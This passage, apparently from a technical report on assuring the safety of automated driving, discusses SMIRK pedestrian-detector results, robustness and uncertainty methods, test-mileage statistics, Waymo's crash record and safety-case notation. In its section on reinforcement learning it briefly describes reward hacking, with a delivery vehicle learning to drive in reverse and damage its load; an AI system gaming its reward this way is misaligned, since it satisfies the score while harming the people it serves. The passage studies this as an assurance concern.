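On its own, the pedestrian detector exceeded the limit on false positives. Its developers had set its confidence threshold to meet that limit on the development images, but it produced twice as many false positives on the verification images and four times as many on the internal test images. The verification and test images both included shapes that were not in its training data.

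The out-of-distribution detector brought the false positives well below the limit by removing 307 of them, but it also removed 2,762 correct detections of people, about nine for each false positive. The test counts a detection as false if the predicted box overlaps too little with the correct one. About half of the original 330 false positives were badly fitting boxes around the boy, who was in the road, so braking would have been right.

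All the lost detections were within 50 metres, and 92% of them were of the construction worker. The number of images in which SMIRK missed him rose from 54 to 2,600, while the number for the woman rose only from 74 to 87. This is probably because he looked unlike the three people in the training images. The overall figure of 3.2% is still within the 7% limit, so a reader who checked only whether SMIRK passed would not learn that it overlooks one kind of person far more often than another.

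The effect could be larger in use. Once SMIRK rejects an object as an anomaly, it continues to treat it as one whatever later frames contain, so a single wrong rejection could prevent braking for the rest of the encounter. Borg and colleagues count images and short sequences, and misses in neighbouring frames tend to occur together (see "Failure modes, fault trees and dependent errors"). A count of how many of the 1,848 verification scenarios included at least one rejection of the pedestrian would be more useful.

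The last row of the table has two limits because the paper is inconsistent. The written requirement is that 99% of five-frame sequences contain no more than one miss, which allows 1% to contain more. The test report uses a limit of 3%. The complete component, at 2.3%, passes the test but fails the written requirement.

Borg and colleagues also ran SMIRK in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. It started braking in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a woman 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit her at 15.99 metres per second. Half a second of braking at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the speed by 3.5 metres per second, so SMIRK probably braked late or with less than full force. Both collisions counted as passes because the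 tests required only that SMIRK start to brake. It did not brake for any of the shapes.

### What the case establishes

SMIRK shows that a small team can follow AMLAS from start to finish and produce a case that outsiders can check. Anyone can find the problem with the construction worker from the published tables, which is an advantage over a confidential safety case. The independent testing also makes the results more credible.

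The case is much weaker as evidence of safety, even for the simulated road. The 93% limit comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the limits on misses and false positives draw on an earlier paper. Borg and colleagues checked that 93% was achievable and compared the four-second trigger with braking distances, but they did not derive the allowed number of misses from an acceptable number of deaths or injuries. Meeting a limit of 7% therefore shows that SMIRK performs as well as its developers required, but not that their requirement was strict enough.

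The example car's team could not use the 7% figure directly, because its own limit applies to whole encounters rather than single images. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question how to define precise measures for safety requirements.

The simulator limits the evidence in other ways. Only scripted objects appear on the road, so the network never has to distinguish a pedestrian from a postbox or a shadow. The camera car stood still while it collected the images. All pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all the shapes shared a simpler one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. They expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to real vehicles, but think the work on data and deployment would change the most.

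### Proofs and robustness tests

Engineers can use formal verification to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range, not only for the images in a test set. Paterson and colleagues give the example of DeepCert, which adds mathematically modelled fog to an image and checks whether any amount below a certain level would change the network's answer. In their illustration, the stop-sign detector meets its requirement up to a fog level of 0.5. The team would then have to show that real fog in the operational design domain never exceeds that level.

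Such a proof applies only to the images the team started from. A network proven to detect a woman in a red coat through modelled fog in one image might still miss a woman in a grey coat in another. The modelled fog also has to resemble real fog. Many proofs concern tiny changes to pixels, which are easy to define but may not correspond to anything that happens on a street. The methods need so much computation that engineers can't yet apply them to many of the large networks used in industry.

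Robustness testing works on networks of any size. Engineers add more and more rain, glare or blur to test images and record where performance drops below the requirement. For the example car, this could show that the limit of 10 mm of rain an hour is too high. But engineers can test only the effects they think of, and two effects that are harmless separately may be harmful together. Robustness tests are therefore most useful for setting operating limits, and proofs for confirming specific properties of small networks.

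### Uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

If a detector's confidence score reliably showed when the detector was likely to be wrong, the car could slow down at those times. Engineers call a score calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right, so nine in ten detections with a score of 90% are correct. They can check this on test images, but the result is only an average. Suppose 1,000 detections have a score of 90%. By day, 760 of 800 are correct, and after dark, 140 of 200. The total is 900, so the score looks calibrated, yet only 70% of the detections after dark are correct. The score also gives no warning of a pedestrian the detector misses altogether.

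Engineers can also estimate uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much their outputs differ, or by running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review both methods in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* and conclude that the estimates are good enough for verification and for systems with low safety requirements, but not for most safety-critical decisions during operation.

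SMIRK's out-of-distribution detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar images well, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unfamiliar. When Borg and colleagues gave it the whole camera picture, it showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog but could not pick out the shapes. It did better with only the area around the object, which is what SMIRK uses. The detector was unreliable at close range, so Borg and colleagues switched it off within 10 metres, a distance the car covers in about half a second at 70 km/h.

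Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "unfamiliar" as meaning "unsafe", because a system may handle an unfamiliar scene well and fail on a familiar one. They also note that detectors have most trouble with inputs that closely resemble the training data but mean something different. Few studies have verified the detection methods in safety-critical settings, and results depend heavily on which unfamiliar examples the testers choose. For example, SMIRK rejected every shape in the verification set, but a cube or a pyramid looks much less like a person than a shop-window dummy does.

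The system's response to a warning matters as much as the warning's accuracy. SMIRK responds to an unfamiliar object by not braking. That may be defensible with an attentive driver, but in the example car it could kill the construction worker. The team should instead make the car slow down when the detector flags an unfamiliar object in its path. But at 30 frames per second, a detector that wrongly flags one frame in 1,000 would raise 108 false alarms an hour, so the team might require several flagged frames in a row before the car reacts.

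### When the component learns by trial and error

AMLAS assumes that developers train a model on a fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the system generates its own experience, so there is no finished dataset to inspect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the process into AMLAS-RL. Developers write plans for training and internal testing instead of preparing datasets for them, and an independent team writes a verification plan.

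The four data properties now apply mainly to the simulator. It must reproduce real movement accurately, cover the whole operating environment and produce the same kind of sensor readings as the real system. Balance means that the system explores a wide enough range of situations. The team must also look for reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through behaviour nobody wanted. A delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse and damage its load.

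Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method with a simulated delivery vehicle that must avoid an obstacle and limit its time in unsafe zones. An independent team tested the vehicle from random starting points and then from points close to the obstacle.

| Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches its destination in at least 60% of trials | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spends at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average |
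| Hits the obstacle in at most 10% of trials | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle failed two requirements in the second set of tests, and Imrie and colleagues advise revising the plans. The tests near the obstacle were worthwhile, but the evidence for the first requirement is weak in both sets. With 500 random starts, a result of 60.8% is compatible with a true success rate of about 56% to 65%. With 250 starts near the obstacle, the range is about 51% to 64%, so the apparent failure could be chance. The average time in unsafe zones also doesn't show how many trials broke the limit. If half the trials spent no time there and half spent 31 steps, the average would be 15.5, even though half the trials broke the limit.

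The team also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle from 5,000 trials and used it to calculate a success rate of 60.4%. The calculation is exact for that model, but the model's probabilities are estimates from the same simulator, so any error in how the simulator represents the real world would also affect the calculated rate.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses learned components in road vehicles. It covers AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds, and deals with insufficient outputs as well as faults. It is a publicly available specification rather than a full international standard.

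Its clauses follow much the same sequence as AMLAS, covering the safety argument, requirements for the AI system, data, testing, safety analysis and monitoring after launch, including what to do when a maker retrains a model. It also adds a safety analysis of the dataset itself, which could cover gaps such as the unlabelled shoes under the parked van.

The specification is used alongside the older standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it with ISO 26262 to a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge, and considers the two sufficient for a system without complex sensors. The example car would also need ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies.

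According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive the AI requirements from sources such as the safety requirements already given to the AI system, the range of inputs it will receive, and weaknesses found during operation. The specification focuses on machine learning in general, and ISO says it does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. It covers language models even less, and *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) found the solutions in the specification and in ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in vehicles.

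Werling and colleagues have a more basic objection. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already derived error rates for the AI component from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. They argue that the older standards give no way to do this for a car that drives itself, even one with a driver ready to take over. SMIRK is missing the same step. The example car does have such a limit, 12 misses in 10,000 conflicts, but it depends on the team's estimates.

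## How much testing and driving proves

Suppose the example car has met 10,000 emergency conflicts on city streets and braked in time in every one. This record does not prove that the car meets its target of at most 1.2 missed pedestrians in 10,000 conflicts (see "What counts as acceptably safe"), because a car that misses 2 in 10,000 on average would still have a 14% chance of the same record. The team needs to know how long the record must be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

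### The 3/n rule

Let p be the chance that the car misses the pedestrian in any one conflict. The chance of n conflicts in a row without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team looks for the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After n conflicts without a miss, the team can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 3/n. Here, 95% confidence means that a car with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing, which is different from a 95% chance that a car that passes is good enough.

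To show a rate of 1.2 in 10,000, the team needs 3 ÷ 0.00012, or 25,000, conflicts without a miss, and more if any miss occurs. At one conflict per 10,000 miles, 25,000 conflicts would take 250 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need more than 11 years to cover that distance.

| Misses during the test | Conflicts needed | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,000 | 250 million |
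| 1 | 39,500 | 395 million |
| 2 | 52,500 | 525 million |
| 3 | 64,600 | 646 million |

A test that allows no misses can easily fail a good car. A car whose true miss rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of getting through 25,000 conflicts without a miss. The team should also decide in advance how many misses to allow. If it plans for none but extends the test to 39,500 conflicts after seeing one, a car exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

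The rule assumes that conflicts are independent. If they came in groups of ten from the same corner on the same evening, and the car always passed or failed all ten together, 25,000 conflicts would count as only 2,500 independent trials. The team could then claim a limit of 12 in 10,000.

The test must also include each type of conflict in the same proportion as in real use. Suppose the car misses people only after dark, and that 20% of real conflicts but only 10% of test conflicts happen then. If the car misses no one in the test, the 2,500 conflicts after dark put an upper bound of 12 in 10,000 on the miss rate in the dark. The miss rate over all real conflicts could then be 2.4 in 10,000, twice the target.

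Finally, the car must stay the same throughout the test, and somebody must notice every miss, including those in which the pedestrian jumps clear.

### Why a grid of simulated scenarios is different

A simulator can produce thousands of conflicts in a day. Suppose the car stops in all 5,000 scenarios of a grid that the team built by combining speeds, distances, lighting and types of pedestrian, much as SMIRK's developers did (see "Evidence for a learned component"). The 3/n rule does not apply to these results, so the team cannot use it to claim a miss rate below 6 in 10,000.

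The designers chose the combinations, so their share of the grid does not show how often they occur on the street. Suppose the car fails in 100 of the 5,000 scenarios, all of them with people lying in the road after dark. That is 2% of the grid, but if such scenarios represent one in 100,000 real conflicts, they add only 0.1 misses per 10,000 real conflicts. If the car instead fails only in one scenario, where a woman steps out from behind a bus, and that scenario represents 1% of real conflicts, the car misses 100 in 10,000.

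The scenarios are not independent either. A car that stops for a pedestrian at 40 km/h will nearly always stop at 39. If the simulator has no random element, running the same grid of scenarios again adds no new evidence.

In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) make the same point about coverage, the share of possible combinations that a team has tested. Even 100% coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown. They propose measuring the probability of failure in a randomly drawn scenario, where each scenario is as likely to be drawn as it is to occur in real use. A team could estimate this from a grid if it knew how common each group of scenarios was and how often the car failed in each. Without those frequencies, a grid can help the team find faults but can't provide that estimate.

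### What was known before driverless cars

Two papers from 1993 showed that testing can prove little about very reliable software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. If it failed at exactly that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

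Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the faults engineers have already found and fixed. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

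Common faults show up first, so each successive fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only once in 5,000 years of running. This pattern also limits what a team gains from fixing the faults it finds in simulation, since many of them might never have mattered on the road.

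Littlewood and Strigini showed that if an observer starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for some time without failure, there is a 50% chance that it will run for at least as long again before failing. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion further hours without failure must therefore first see a billion hours without failure, or start with very strong evidence of another kind.

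Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did this calculation for cars. In 2013, US crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone, consistent with the 3/n rule. If the fleet were 20% safer, it would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They concluded that companies cannot prove safety before launch by test driving alone.

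### Starting from earlier evidence

The 3/n rule leaves out everything the team knew before the road test, such as its checks of the radar brake. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge. An assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, then updates these probabilities, called the prior, with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior for a rate that nobody has measured, and when failures are rare, the answer depends heavily on the prior.

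*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less from the assessor. The assessor might state only that they are 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result.

If there are no deaths, the worst case is a 90% chance that the car only just meets that goal and a 10% chance that it is no safer than a human driver, which gives starting odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence means raising the odds to 19 to 1, a factor of about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs to raise the odds by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

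For the example car, 90% confidence in a miss rate 100 times below the target would reduce the test from 25,000 conflicts to about 6,300. But one failure can undo the advantage. By the same formula, a single death raises the 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the classical figure rises only from 275 million to 435 million. The increase is so large because, under the least favourable prior, the assessor's 90% confidence is now in an almost perfect car. A death is so unlikely with such a car that observing one removes almost all of that confidence.

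The method's conclusion is only as reliable as the opening statement. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that statement on safety subsystems simple enough for conventional verification, or on past experience with similar products. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) warns that expensive analyses are often wrong when they claim that accidents are very improbable. The example car's team would have made that mistake if it had treated misses in successive frames as independent.

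### Minor events, weighted samples and simulation

Teams can also count events that are more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a fleet injures people no more often than human drivers do, and that 1.6 million miles without a crash would show the same for reported crashes. A team can draw conclusions about deaths from these counts only by assuming that the fleet's ratio of minor to fatal crashes matches that of human drivers. Another popular proxy is the trend in how often test drivers take over, which Zhao and colleagues consider useful for planning but not for safety claims.

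In importance sampling, engineers test dangerous situations more often than they occur, then weight the results to match their real frequency. Suppose people in dark coats on wet nights make up one in 1,000 real conflicts, and the car misses 1% of them. In 10,000 ordinary conflicts, the team would see about ten such people and probably no misses. If half of 10,000 simulated conflicts involved such people, the team would see about 50 misses. Weighted to their real frequency, these add 0.1 misses per 10,000 conflicts.

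The estimate for people in dark coats is now good, provided that the team knows how common they are and the simulator represents them properly. But even with no misses in the other 5,000 simulated conflicts, the team can only bound the miss rate for everyone else at 6 in 10,000. Importance sampling reduces the testing needed for dangers the team has identified, but unknown dangers still require a large number of tests.

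A simulator can supply those numbers if situations arise in its traffic about as often as they do on real roads. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 such runs of the planning software from Autoware, an open-source driving system. The software crashed about four times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver. The simulator gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings, so the test could not have revealed perception errors, such as missing a pedestrian.

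The simulator does not have to be very accurate to support a result that poor. Even if it exaggerated the crash rate a hundredfold, Autoware would still look much worse than a person. Showing that a car misses only 1.2 pedestrians in 10,000 requires a far more accurate simulator. If the team staged 300 conflicts on a test track, repeated them in the simulator and got the same outcome every time, the 3/n rule would still allow up to 1% of conflicts to end differently in reality, which is 83 times the target.

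Comparing measurements gives more information than comparing outcomes. If the simulated detector registers people an average of 3 metres earlier than the real one, the team can correct for the difference. Still, Zhao and colleagues (2025) find no rigorous method for converting a simulator's accuracy into a statement about risk, and offer only a first example of how one might work.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reviews many proposals for reducing road testing under ISO 21448. All had gaps or other serious weaknesses, and none could fully replace driving. The automotive supplier Continental funded the review and would have benefited from a more encouraging result.

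### Waymo's record

The best evidence from driving comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock could discuss only 1.3 million miles driven by Waymo's predecessor at Google. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo's researchers compare the crashes that the company must report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault, with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out motorways. Because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, they give more weight to human drivers' crashes in the places where Waymo drives most. They also raise the injury-crash figure for human drivers, since NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

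| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury, pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury, cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |

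The counts are approximate. The intervals are calculated from them on the assumption that crashes are independent and the human benchmark is exact, so the intervals reflect chance but not errors in the comparison.

Two peer-reviewed studies by Waymo staff used the same general approach over fewer miles. One found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, close to the latest figure, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The other found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries over 56.7 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo's advantage has therefore lasted as the company expanded.

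The reduction varies by type of crash, however. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Waymo does not publish who was at fault. Human drivers may be running into robotaxis just as they run into other vehicles, but needless braking by the robotaxis would also produce such crashes, and these figures can't separate the two causes.

The reduction also varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because the human benchmark differs. The benchmark was 2.49 injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rates were 0.86 and 0.67, respectively. Any error in the benchmark would therefore greatly affect the result.

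### What the record says about deaths

Waymo does not compare fatal crashes separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate for American drivers at 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, human drivers would have three or four fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo had none over that distance, it could conclude only that its rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, the lower end of the human range. The national figure also includes motorways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide to the rate on city streets.

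If Waymo's cars are as safe as the injury figures suggest, driving data may soon show that they have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. If they prevent 80% of fatal crashes, about 580 million miles would give a four-in-five chance of showing this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles in four cities. Six months later, the total was 271.3 million in five cities. At that pace, it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027.

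Until then, using injuries as a proxy for deaths assumes a fixed ratio between minor crashes and deaths. Human drivers have one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes, while Waymo has one for every 61. The difference is in Waymo's favour, but it undermines that assumption.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers have, but it cannot reveal new kinds of fatal error, such as a car moving off with someone underneath.

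### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking, so it is easier to beat than a careful driver in a new car. Waymo replies that the benchmark shows how its cars change current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. If such drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's cars would have 64% fewer than them, compared with 82% fewer than the average.

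In insurance data, limiting the comparison to newer human-driven cars made little difference. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for all human-driven cars, and 90% fewer than for recent models with modern driver assistance.

Another objection, which Quartz (2026) attributes to analysts, is that Waymo's cars drive only on city streets the company has already mapped. Waymo has excluded motorways from the human figures as well, and adjusted for location. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo could not adjust for time of day because the public mileage figures are annual averages. Waymo's cities also have little snow. These limits matter less for judging its present service than for predicting how the cars would perform in different conditions, such as winter in Minneapolis.

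The company also collects its own data and employs the researchers who wrote the main studies. But the law requires the crash reports, and anyone can download the mileage and the list of crashes and repeat the calculation. The correction for injury crashes not reported to police is contested but matters little. Without it, the reduction falls from 82% to about 74%.

The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car may have contributed, because police statistics don't count such vehicles either. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and the two cars behind it swerve into each other, the comparison doesn't count the robotaxi. Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, which can lower its injury count because nobody is inside to be hurt. Waymo points out that airbags deploy in empty cars too, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

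### Other operators

No other company's record supports a similar table. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every operator that files federal crash reports, but it compares only the mix of crash types because the reports don't include mileage. If junction crashes make up a smaller share of a company's total, the company may have fewer of them or more crashes of other types. Raw totals don't show crash rates either. As *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* notes, Tesla accounts for most reports about driver assistance, which may reflect how many cars it has more than their risk per mile.

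Cruise's estimate for collisions like the one in San Francisco works out to 0.01 to 0.1 per million miles, although it came from a single event. Waymo's rate for all crashes with serious injuries or deaths is about 0.01 per million miles. On this rough comparison, one type of accident at Cruise might have been between one and nine times as frequent as all of Waymo's serious crashes combined.

Under the 3/n rule, a newcomer with no injury crashes would have to publish data from about 0.8 million miles of driving to show a lower rate than Waymo's human benchmark. For serious injuries, it would need about 14 million miles. It would also need a benchmark for its own streets, and would have to use the same unit as that benchmark, either crashes or crashed vehicles. American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one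 vehicle. A company that compared its crashed-vehicle rate with the police crash rate would look almost twice as dangerous as it was.

### After a software update

Waymo has now driven more than the 250 million miles the example car would need, but with many releases of its software. It pools their data because splitting it by release would leave too few crashes for each one. The pooled figures are therefore an average across releases, weighted towards recent ones, and do not show that next month's release will be as good.

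On a strict reading, each update resets the count to zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software. It treats data from earlier versions of a learned component as probably unusable, because nobody can explain how the component has changed. Littlewood and Strigini argue more generally that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, which only a long period without failure can rule out.

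A less strict approach treats the old version's driving record as partial evidence that the new version is safe. Zhao and colleagues (2020) suppose that the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it was as safe as a human driver. The number of miles the new version must drive then depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no less safe than the old one.

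| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles the old version needed because the assessor had 90% confidence in the old version's design before it drove, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. An assessor with equally good evidence for the new design could start from that evidence instead and would need fewer miles.

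The company's history of updates could support the confidence figure. If an observer starts with no opinion of a process and it then succeeds n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini give the expected chance of success next time as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 50 updates that made nothing worse, this is 51/52, or 98%. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, the company would then need about 35 million new miles, which Waymo's fleet drives in about two months. Most companies have no fleet that large, and at Waymo, passengers and pedestrians would bear the risk while the company gathered the evidence.

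A change of surroundings raises the same problem. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving, and assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. They leave software updates for later work.

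The example car's team can keep more of its evidence than these exchange rates suggest if it has stored the camera and radar recordings from the car's conflicts. It can run the new detector on the recordings and count the pedestrians it misses, without more driving. This works for detection because the images recorded before the car brakes don't depend on which detector is running. It works less well for the planner, because if the car had braked earlier, its cameras and radar would have recorded a different scene from then on. The recordings also lose their value as a test if the developers train the new detector on them, and they will want to do that with every pedestrian the old one missed.

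## Building, challenging and maintaining the safety case

The example car's team now has an acceptance criterion, a list of hazards, requirements and test results. In the safety case, the team must explain how these support the conclusion that the car is acceptably safe, clearly enough for an outsider to find the weak points. Makers seeking approval under the new UN rules must submit a safety case (see "What counts as acceptably safe").

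### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the radar brake catches at least nine in ten of the pedestrians the camera misses". Evidence is factual material, such as a test log, and an argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that people most want to claim that the whole system is safe or secure, but that this claim is usually too vague to test. Engineers therefore break it into narrower claims until evidence can directly support or refute each one. Any claim they assert without justification is an assumption.

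Goal structuring notation (GSN) is a way to diagram this reasoning. Rectangles contain claims, called "goals", and circles contain evidence, called "solutions". Parallelograms contain "strategies", which explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, and rounded boxes give the context. Here is part of the example car's case, written as a table with illustrative figures.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
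| Goal 1 | The car is acceptably safe for pedestrians on the streets where it works |
| Context | The operational design domain, and the limit of 1.2 deaths per billion miles from missed pedestrians |
| Strategy | Deal with each hazard in turn |
| Goal 2 (hazard: no braking with a person in the car's path) | The car misses at most 1.2 pedestrians in 10,000 emergency conflicts |
| Strategy | Multiply the detector's miss rate by the share of those misses that the radar brake also misses |
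| Goal 3 (requirement) | The detector misses at most 12 pedestrians in 10,000 emergency conflicts |
| Solution for Goal 3 | Two misses in 5,300 conflicts that the maker's human-driven cars recorded over 53 million miles |
| Goal 4 (requirement) | The radar brake catches at least nine in ten of the pedestrians the detector misses |
| Solution for Goal 4 | The radar brake worked in all 30 track trials with dummies that the detector had missed |

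Both sets of results are just large enough to support their goals with 95% confidence. A full version would also need goals for the planner and the brakes, and for the other hazards, such as moving with someone underneath.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021), from the British consultancy Adelard, uses a similar notation but allows only five kinds of step. An author may split a claim into parts, replace it with an equivalent claim, make it more precise, calculate or prove it, or support it with evidence. Each step also needs a "side claim" to justify it. For the multiplication under Goal 2, the side claim is that Goal 4 concerns only the pedestrians the detector misses. Without it, an author could easily go back to treating the two sensors as independent.

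### What a full case has to cover

A tidy safety case diagram can still leave out a whole subject, such as what the car does in a flood. SACE, the York group's method, guards against such omissions with eight phases. As McDermid and colleagues describe it, the team ends each phase by filling in a ready-made GSN pattern with the documents it has just produced.

| SACE phase | What the example car's case has to show |
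|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | The limits on streets, rain, snow and low sun are right |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Few dangerous scenarios are missing from the list |
| 3. Safe operating concept | The planned behaviour is safe in normal driving, in a cloudburst and after losing contact with the remote operator |
| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements such as "firm braking starts within 0.8 seconds" would produce that behaviour |
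| 5. Design | The detector, planner and radar brake together can meet the requirements |
| 6. Hazardous failures | The car copes with broken parts and with missed or misclassified pedestrians |
| 7. Operation outside the context | The car stays safe if it ends up outside its limits |
| 8. Verification | Tests and simulations show that the finished car meets the requirements |

In the first phase, for example, the pattern's top goal is that the operating context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation. The goals below it cover the operating domain and the scenarios, and each has a validation report as its solution. The first five phases work mostly downwards from the car's purpose, while the sixth works upwards from individual failures, so it can reveal problems that the team overlooked earlier.

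McDermid and colleagues propose a separate ethical argument about benefits, harms, human autonomy and fairness. This argument can change what counts as acceptably safe. For the example car, it could justify a separate limit on pedestrian deaths.

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous vehicles, makes the safety case its central requirement. It lists many topics, and the safety case must address each one or explain why it does not apply. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements after launch that test the case's claims. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues group it with standards that set objectives without prescribing how to meet them.

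The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, gives a shorter list of objectives in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC, 2022) and sorts them into three levels. One objective at the level of the whole vehicle is to define acceptably safe behaviour. The architecture level deals with tolerating faults, and it requires the system to tolerate inputs that are inconsistent with its training. The lowest level covers the software and hardware of each computation and aims to prevent faults. The club does not prescribe a structure for the argument, and a team may treat an objective superficially if it can justify doing so. The club acknowledges that the objectives have a stronger basis in theory than in practice and are not yet "proven through use".

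Adelard's templates add the most detail on learned components and change. They cover requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, a learned sensor, and how the system adapts over time. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues describe them as scaffolding, not a legal form with blanks to fill in. For each part, they discuss possible evidence and list reasons the argument might fail. These lists are probably the most useful to the example car's team, which can draw its own diagram but may not think of every way it could be wrong.

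### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a safety case. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false. For Goal 3, it could be new recordings in which the detector misses 40 pedestrians in 10,000. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. An example would be the discovery that the developers had trained the detector on the same 5,300 conflicts they later used to test it.

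Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, use an earlier scheme that separates doubts about context, evidence and inference. Each kind needs a different remedy. If annotators overlooked pedestrians in the recordings, somebody has to relabel the recordings, but repeating an accurate test won't help if the conclusion doesn't follow from it.

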